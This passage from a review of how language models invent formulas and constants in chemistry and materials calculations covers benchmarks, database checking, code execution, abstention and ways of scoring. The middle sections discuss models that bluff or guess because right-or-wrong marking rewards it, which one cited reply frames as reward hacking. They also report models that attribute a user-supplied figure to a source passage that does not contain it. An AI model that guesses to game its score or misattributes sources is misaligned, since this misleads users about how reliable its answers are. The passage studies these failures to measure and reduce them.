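Polat and colleagues tested a program that extracts factual claims from a model's answer and checks them against PubChem (a database of molecules), the Materials Project and a database of calculated molecular properties. The program supplies the reference value only when a claim fails, and the model then rewrites the answer. Among answers that gave a molecular formula, the error rate fell from 22 to 4 per cent, though the gain depended heavily on the model.

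| Model | Wrong molecular formulas before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

For formation energies, errors fell only from 31 to 24 per cent. The models corrected 80 to 97 per cent of the errors that the program flagged, whatever the type of claim, but the program flagged far fewer of the wrong energies. Suppose that a share $e$ of the claims is wrong at first, that the program flags a share $d$ of these, and that the model corrects a share $c$ of the flagged ones. The program also flags a share $f$ of the correct claims by mistake, and the model spoils a share $s$ of those. The final error rate is then

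$$e(1 - dc) + (1 - e)fs.$$

For molecular formulas, $d$ was 0.82 and $c$ was 0.97. Without the second term, which covers the harm, the result is $0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97) = 0.045$, close to the observed 4 per cent. For formation energies, $d$ was only 0.19, so even perfect correction would have removed less than a fifth of the errors.

Formatting alone can prevent detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of the molecular formulas wrong, and the program corrected almost none of them because the model wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

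The high correction rates show that models readily accept supplied values. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the wrong value of 0.220 for the copolymer just as readily, so a database used as an aid has to return the right entry. This is difficult for crystals. When Polat and colleagues replaced the pre-matched entries with a live search, the search found only about a fifth of the rarer crystals and returned the most stable form of a compound instead of the one named. A search for diamond, for example, would return graphite.

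The entry must also use the same definition as the question. The Materials Project computes its band gaps with a quantum calculation that puts them 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured values. A simple check against these computed values flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. A program that "corrected" them would have replaced measured data with a known underestimate. Similarly, Düzkar found that the enthalpies of air from CoolProp, a standard property library, differ from textbook values by about 126 kJ/kg. A solver who takes one enthalpy from CoolProp and the other from a textbook table would carry that offset into the result.

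A database adds little for universal constants. The models in the study by Polat and colleagues could already reproduce nearly all of them, and the checking program made the strongest models slightly worse. The program helped much more with the half-lives of rare isotopes. It therefore makes sense to connect tables of obscure properties first, as the memorisation results of Busch and colleagues would suggest.

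Solvers can also query a general reference tool. *Physics Supernova* (2025) describes a system that can send questions to WolframAlpha, which computes answers from curated data. The tool improved the system's results on ten expert-knowledge problems that the researchers wrote to need reference data. This shows that the system can use the tool, but not how often ordinary problems call for it.

### Libraries that models write themselves

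*ChemAgent* (2025) gives a model a library that grows as the model works. The model splits a chemistry problem into smaller ones and solves each by recalling formulas, reasoning from them and running Python code. A further prompt is for checking whether the formulas and constants are correct and for scoring the whole solution strictly from 0 to 1.

Asking about constants separately is a good idea because a judge scoring the whole solution can easily overlook them. But the scoring prompt includes no handbook values to compare them with. If the judge accepts an invented activation energy and the solution enters the library, the model can later retrieve its own invention as an established example. The library's maintainers could prevent this by requiring an outside reference for every stored constant and a derivation or citation for every formula.

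### Running code

Code corrects errors in arithmetic but not in physics. In the screw dislocation problem, Python would have kept DeepSeek-V3 from dropping a power of ten. In the nickel oxide problem, it would have made the answer worse, because the invented formula gives a result that is off by 18 orders of magnitude when calculated correctly, and the arithmetic error reduced that to 13.

In MatSciBench, models could write one block of Python and see its output before answering. In the 2026 results, this raised the scores of four of the five models on the 1,025 questions without images, but in the October 2025 version it helped only two of five.

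| Model | Without code (%) | With code (%) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.54 | 64.78 | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.02 | 68.78 | +18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.49 | 68.39 | −1 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.78 | 69.46 | +7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.41 | 70.15 | +28 |

Zhang and colleagues report that code reduced numerical errors for every model. The overall gain was only 1.5 percentage points, so arithmetic limited these models only slightly.

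OmniMatBench gave the opposite result. Liu and colleagues tested three models on 150 questions from materials physics, materials chemistry and functional materials. They also tried supplying the correct formulas before the model wrote its code.

| Model | Without code (%) | With code (%) | With code and correct formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.65 | 19.06 | 21.59 |
| o3 | 23.67 | 18.42 | 22.25 |
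| Intern-S1-Pro | 27.69 | 25.38 | 27.82 |

GPT-5.5's loss of 8.6 points is about 13 questions. Liu and colleagues explain that the programs often ran properly but used the wrong parameters or the wrong formula. This explains why code didn't help, but not why scores fell, since the models had the same knowledge when they answered without code. Something about the procedure must have made their answers worse, unless much of the drop is chance.

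The most likely cause is that code was compulsory. The model's first reply had to be a program with no answer, even for a question about reading a graph or deriving an expression. The program could use only Python's standard library, which has no tools for algebra and includes mathematical constants such as π but no physical ones. The model therefore had to type the gas constant or an electron's mass from memory, as it would have done without code. It was also allowed only one program, so it couldn't fix a bug and run the code again.

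Marking could also explain some of the difference. OmniMatBench lacks MatSciBench's 5 per cent tolerance, so a model can lose a mark by copying too many digits from the program's output. OmniMatBench's questions also include images and tables, so the model has to extract numbers from them before it can write code. GPT-5.5 and o3 are reasoning models that already do long calculations before answering, so they had less to gain than the non-reasoning models in MatSciBench.

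Nobody has tested these explanations separately. One could rerun the 150 questions with optional code, then mark the original and new answers both exactly and with a 5 per cent tolerance. If GPT-5.5's loss disappeared when code became optional, the compulsory program caused it. If the loss disappeared only under the wider tolerance, the cause was probably rounding.

Even when code doesn't raise the score, it makes inventions easier to find, because a program can't run until every quantity has a value. A program for the fatigue problem would show numbers for the alloy's constants that GPT-5.5 left out of its working, and a reader could look up each one.

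## Designing the test and counting the errors

Two graders can find the same inventions in a set of solutions and still publish very different hallucination rates. In a constructed set of 1,000 solutions, for example, 300 have a wrong final answer. An invention appears in 60 of these wrong solutions and is the first error in 25 of those 60. Another 40 solutions contain an invention but have the right answer.

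| What the grader counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 solutions where an invention is the first error | 300 wrong solutions | 8.3% |
| 60 wrong solutions with any invention | 300 wrong solutions | 20% |
| 25 solutions where an invention is the first error | 1,000 solutions | 2.5% |
| 60 wrong solutions with any invention | 1,000 solutions | 6% |
| 100 solutions with any invention, right or wrong | 1,000 solutions | 10% |

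All five rates are correct, and the highest is eight times the lowest. The 10 per cent rate is the most useful for anyone reusing a model's working, because it includes inventions that did not make the answer wrong. For understanding why a model fails, the 20 per cent rate is more useful. The MatSciBench procedure, which assigns one label to each wrong solution, would give a rate of about 8.3 per cent.

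The first-error count leaves out 35 solutions because the solver made some other mistake before inventing a formula or constant. Counting only the first error makes sense where later errors follow from it, but it misses inventions unrelated to that error.

The share of wrong solutions that contain inventions can also rise when a model improves, even if the number of inventions stays the same. Suppose 60 of 300 wrong solutions contain inventions, which is 20 per cent. If a Python interpreter corrected 100 solutions that had only arithmetic slips, 200 wrong solutions would remain, and the same 60 would make up 30 per cent of them. The choice of denominator also affects rates calculated from real counts. Gemini 2.0 Flash's nine solutions with hallucinated content are about 2 per cent of its labelled errors but less than 1 per cent of the questions without images.

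The definition of hallucination can change the rate even more. If 45 other wrong solutions misapply a real formula, a grader who counts those as hallucinations would classify 35 per cent of wrong solutions that way instead of 20. Li and colleagues' scheme for mathematics also counts arithmetic slips, so the rate under it could approach 100 per cent.

The judge also makes errors, which affect the measured rate. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contain invented formulas or constants, a judge that finds 70 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900 gives a rate of 11.5 per cent. A more cautious judge that finds 50 and wrongly flags 1 per cent gives 5.9 per cent. The first figure is closer to the true 10 per cent, but 45 of the 115 flagged solutions contain no inventions.

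Sampling error is smaller than most of these effects. For 25 out of 300 (8.3 per cent), the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5.7 to 12 per cent. A larger test would narrow the interval but would not move the estimate closer to 20 per cent.

### An unstated convention

The wording of a question can turn a defensible solution into an error. In the MatSciBench question on Avrami kinetics, $n$ is 2 and $k$ is $5 \times 10^{-4}$ with time in seconds, and the solver has to compute "the rate of some reaction". The reference solution uses a textbook convention, one divided by the half-transformation time $t_{0.5}$:

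$$t_{0.5} = \left(\frac{\ln 2}{k}\right)^{1/n} = 37.2\ \text{s}, \qquad \text{rate} = \frac{1}{t_{0.5}} = 0.0269\ \text{s}^{-1}.$$

DeepSeek-V3 took the rate to be the derivative of the transformed fraction, which is closer to what the word means in most of chemistry:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = nkt^{n-1}e^{-kt^n} = 10^{-3}\,t\,e^{-5\times10^{-4}t^2}.$$

The model added that a reader could substitute a specific time for $t$. Zhang and colleagues object that it never evaluated the derivative at the half-transformation point. Doing so gives 0.0186 per second, which is 31 per cent below the reference answer and would also have been marked wrong. No choice of time gives the reference answer, because the derivative never exceeds 0.0192 per second. Taking the average rate up to the halfway point instead gives 0.0134 per second.

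The derivative appears in neither the question nor the reference solution, so a judge could have labelled it an invention instead of a comprehension error. Adding "define the rate as $1/t_{0.5}$" to the question would have prevented the dispute.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one interpretation, from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack information the solver needs. The Avrami question is ambiguous, but someone who has learned only one meaning of "rate" will see nothing to ask about. It is an exception to the paper's argument that ambiguity tends to be the easier of the two to notice because the competing readings are already in the request. The more reliable safeguard is to have a second specialist solve each question from its text alone, and to reword any question where that specialist gets a different answer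 for a good reason.

### Questions with a missing value

The copper-platinum question is slightly underspecified because it omits the densities that its reference solution uses. A solver can remember those or look them up, but could not find the required cell edge in a handbook if the question omitted it. Test designers should decide in advance which values a solver may supply from outside the question and what counts as a source. Otherwise, one grader will count a remembered density as an invention and another will accept a made-up one.

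When nobody could look up a value, a model has several options besides inventing one. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort responses into five types and give each a score, which they use as a training reward. The constructed examples in the table use the earlier second-order reaction, with a starting concentration of 0.100 M and a time of 100 seconds but no rate constant.

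| Response | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing value | Requests the rate constant $k$ | 1.0 |
| Answers with a formula | $[\text{A}] = 1/(10 + 100k)$ | 0.6 |
| Declines | States that the question gives too little information | 0.3 |
| States an assumption | Gives 0.0714 M, "assuming $k$ = 0.040" | −0.3 |
| Invents silently | Gives 0.0714 M | −1.0 |

DeepSeek-V3's Avrami answer left the time as a variable, so on this scale it might have earned 0.6. MatSciBench gave it nothing.

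The negative score for stated assumptions seems too harsh for chemistry. An expert who needs a temperature often assumes 298 K and says so, and a reader can easily check or change that assumption. The score is fairer when a solution assumes a rate constant for an unnamed reaction, where 0.040 is no more reasonable than 40. A chemistry version of the scale could credit assumptions supported by a handbook or a common standard.

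Tong and colleagues tested models on 274 mathematics, logic and everyday word problems, each with a missing or conflicting premise, and used GPT-5 to classify the responses. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on complete problems only, rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 83.7 to 93.9 per cent, but its score on the incomplete test problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When they made about 30 per cent of the training problems incomplete and applied the five-way reward to those, the model scored 51.7 on the incomplete test problems and 91.5 per cent on GSM8K. On the university science problems in SciBench, it scored 53.7, compared with 56.0 after training on complete problems only. Prompting the model to express uncertainty produced a score of 9.6 on the incomplete test problems.

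This is good evidence that rewarding only final answers can change how a model treats a gap, but the effect isn't universal. The same training slightly raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.3 to 6.2. The score also doesn't measure how often a model invents. On a separate set of unanswerable problems, training Qwen3-8B on complete problems lowered its behaviour score from 33.5 to 8.8, while a simpler score for abstention rose only from 72.6 to 74.1. Two reasonable scores can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the same model got worse.

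Incomplete questions are easy to produce in mathematics. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a procedure that deletes one sentence containing a number, leaves the final question intact, and then asks a language model whether the problem is still solvable. Materials problems need more care, as the MatSciBench resilience problem shows. Its first sentence gives the modulus of resilience, and deleting that sentence makes the question unanswerable. The Young's modulus is in the final question, so the procedure would never remove it. If someone removed it by hand, a good solver could still look it up in a handbook and finish the problem.

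A model may notice that a problem is missing a necessary condition and still answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures detection and abstention separately. The distinction is useful in chemistry, but answering anyway isn't always wrong. In the copper-platinum problem, for example, DeepSeek-V3 replaced the missing lattice parameters with real atomic radii.

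The wording of the question can also determine whether a model flags missing information. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compares two versions of a word problem whose text gives no price. When the final question mentions only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that the total in dollars cannot be determined. When the question supplies a made-up price of $3 per item, the model multiplies it by 14 and answers $42. Using the price the user supplied seems reasonable. In other examples, models do worse and attribute the supplied figure to a source passage that doesn't contain it. If a model did the same with a density in a chemistry solution, a careless source check would miss the error.

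Older tests suggested that reasoning models handle missing information especially badly. In examples from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), non-reasoning models soon noticed the missing premise and declined or asked for it, while reasoning models wrote at length and answered from their own assumptions. Huang, Qin and colleagues also found in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) that reasoning models failed to ask for missing information in mathematics problems. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also reports failures by reasoning models, on a much wider set of questions that includes some science. Its definition of abstention covers admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty and pointing out what makes a question unanswerable, so it doesn't distinguish a helpful formula from a bare refusal.

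*Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) found that no model consistently abstained from science questions when the necessary context was missing or irrelevant, and that models were less likely to abstain on yes-or-no questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models at high reasoning effort on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. Abstention rates depended much more on the model than on whether the correct answer was among the choices. Removing the correct answer raised the rate by only about 5 percentage points on average, whereas the rate with it present ranged from 0 to 63 per cent across models.

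Those results also show why a test needs complete questions as well as incomplete ones, since a model that declines everything would get a perfect score on the incomplete set. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* recommends reporting false abstention, false commitment and accuracy when the model answers. In a hypothetical chemistry test with 100 complete and 100 incomplete questions, a model might decline 10 of the complete ones (10 per cent false abstention), answer 40 of the incomplete ones (40 per cent false commitment) and get 72 of its 90 answers to complete questions right (80 per cent accuracy when it answers). None of the tests above focuses on chemistry or materials calculations, so nobody knows what these figures would be for a current model.

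### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guesses

The usual marking scheme gives a model no reason to decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in an exam. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average. Any guess that has a chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

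A tolerance makes guessing more attractive. In the resilience problem, a solver who remembers only that the Young's modulus of steel is around 200 GPa gets full marks.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The calculation questions in MatSciBench, QCBench and OmniMatBench also give no credit for abstaining.

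The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model so. The instructions would name a confidence threshold $t$, and each wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so to maximize its score, a model should answer when its confidence is above $t$ and otherwise decline.

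Two hypothetical models can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. One leaves the other 300 unanswered, and the second guesses on them and gets 30 right.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 730 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 700 | 460 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 700 | −80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 700 | −1,700 |

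(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

Kalai and colleagues mention several human examinations that penalise wrong answers, including the JEE, an Indian entrance examination for engineering.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong marking, but not how much of the invention in real solutions comes from that incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a friendly reply, makes this point. Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but they don't separate the two by experiment. The reply compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model probably lacks the knowledge in both cases, but the honest response differs. A chemistry version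 could ask for the density of a rarely studied alloy and the density of one that doesn't exist.

Missing knowledge is surely part of the cause. Kalai and colleagues also prove that even error-free training text leads to errors about arbitrary facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its initial training. A density that appears in only one paper is similar, though chemical trends sometimes allow a reasonable estimate. A better marking scheme can't supply the missing density, but it could lead the model to answer "I don't know".

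*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses two other explanations alongside the scoring explanation, and neither rules it out. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The other is that human raters, whose preferences guide training, tend to reward responses that agree with them. Because the proof covers all inputs, a model could still invent nothing on a set of textbook problems. A model that always declined would achieve this but be useless, so the marking has to balance errors against refusals.

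A penalty for wrong answers would have limits in chemistry even if every test adopted it. It applies to the final answer, so a solver who invents a constant that cancels wouldn't be penalized. The penalty is also the same for an arithmetic slip as for an invented rate law. It works only if a model's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy, and Kurban and colleagues found a model that was usually more confident in its physically impossible claims than in its other claims. The penalty wouldn't help with the Avrami question either, because the question's intended meaning depends on context outside the prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of error doesn't cover such questions.

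Training can use a similar idea. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that rewarding only correctness encourages guessing, and that it often makes a model's confidence less reliable. They have the model state its confidence $p$ and add a second term to the reward. In the form that *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives, the reward is

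$$R = c - (p - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is 10 per cent, a model that honestly states 0.1 earns 0.01 on average, while one that claims 0.9 earns −0.63. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. A user can then choose a threshold and ignore answers below it. Damani and colleagues report that training with such a reward improved both accuracy and confidence estimates, so honesty about uncertainty need not cost correct answers.

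### Two versions of the same test

Scores can change even when the test and the models keep the same names. Zhang and colleagues published MatSciBench results in October 2025 and again for a conference in August 2026. Both versions have the same source textbooks, tolerance and number of questions. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, on questions without images.

| Model | October 2025 | August 2026 | Change |
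|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.44 | 68.49 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 64.88 | 75.02 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with code | 61.66 | 68.39 | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.95 | 75.22 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.73 | 68.49 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.37 | 74.44 | −2.9 |
| o4-mini | 74.34 | 71.22 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with code | 71.51 | 64.78 | −6.7 |

GPT-5's gain amounts to 104 questions. It moved from fifth to second among the six reasoning models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to third. In the first version, GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length. Running Python lowered GPT-4.1's score by nine percentage points in 2025 and by almost nothing in 2026.

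The 2026 paper gives no reason for these changes where it describes its models and marking. Chance probably does not explain the larger changes, because overall scores varied by well under one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues ran seven small and medium-sized models three times each. Larger reasoning models may vary more.

An unexplained change in accuracy also affects any hallucination rate calculated as a share of wrong solutions. GPT-4.1 with code had 393 wrong answers in the first version and 324 in the second. If 20 wrong answers in each version had contained an invention, the rate would have risen from 5.1 to 6.2 per cent. Anyone who cites a MatSciBench figure should therefore give the version as well as the model, and should not combine an accuracy from one version with an error count from the other.

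### Questions that a model has seen before

A test is contaminated if its questions or their solutions were in a model's training data. Contamination can make a model seem less prone to inventing formulas and constants than it is, because a model that has memorised a worked solution doesn't have to recall a law or constant separately. MatSciBench is vulnerable to contamination because its questions come from widely used textbooks whose solutions are accessible online.

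Zhang and colleagues found almost no signs of memorised questions in five small models. Those models scored only 7 to 33 per cent on the test, so they are a poor guide to the strongest ones. The method needs a model researchers can run on their own machines, and the researchers did not apply it to GPT-5 or any other leading model.

Changing the questions is a more direct check. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics when the wording of the questions changed. The drop might be smaller for calculations, but calculation problems are easy to vary. If the resilience problem gave 2.5 MPa and 200 GPa instead of 2.07 and 207, the answer would be 1,000 MPa, and a model that still answered 926 would be reciting a memorized answer. Researchers could count invented formulas and constants separately in the original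 and altered versions, since only the second count measures how often they appear when the model has to build the solution itself.

### What to disclose with a hallucination rate

A reader can interpret a published rate, or recalculate it under another rule, if the report gives the following:

- the exact models, the dates of the runs, the version of the test, the prompts and settings, and any access to code, search or formulas;
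- the definition of an invention, with examples, and whether it includes invented constants, invented inputs, stated assumptions and misapplied formulas;
- the number of questions, of solutions, of wrong solutions and of solutions that someone actually inspected for inventions;
- the number of solutions with any invention and the number where it is the first error, with separate figures for right and wrong final answers;
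- the rule for choosing a label when a solution contains several errors;
- the tolerance, and the share of reference solutions that a specialist checked and found faulty;
- the judge, its instructions, whether it saw the reference solution, and its rates of missed inventions and false alarms against human labels;
- which constants the questions supply, which ones the solver has to know, and which conventions the questions leave unstated;
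- whether the model could decline or ask for information, what the instructions told it about this, and how the marking treated such responses;
- any check for contamination, and the models to which it applied;
- the number of runs and a confidence interval for each rate;
- the solutions themselves, with the line that contains each invention.
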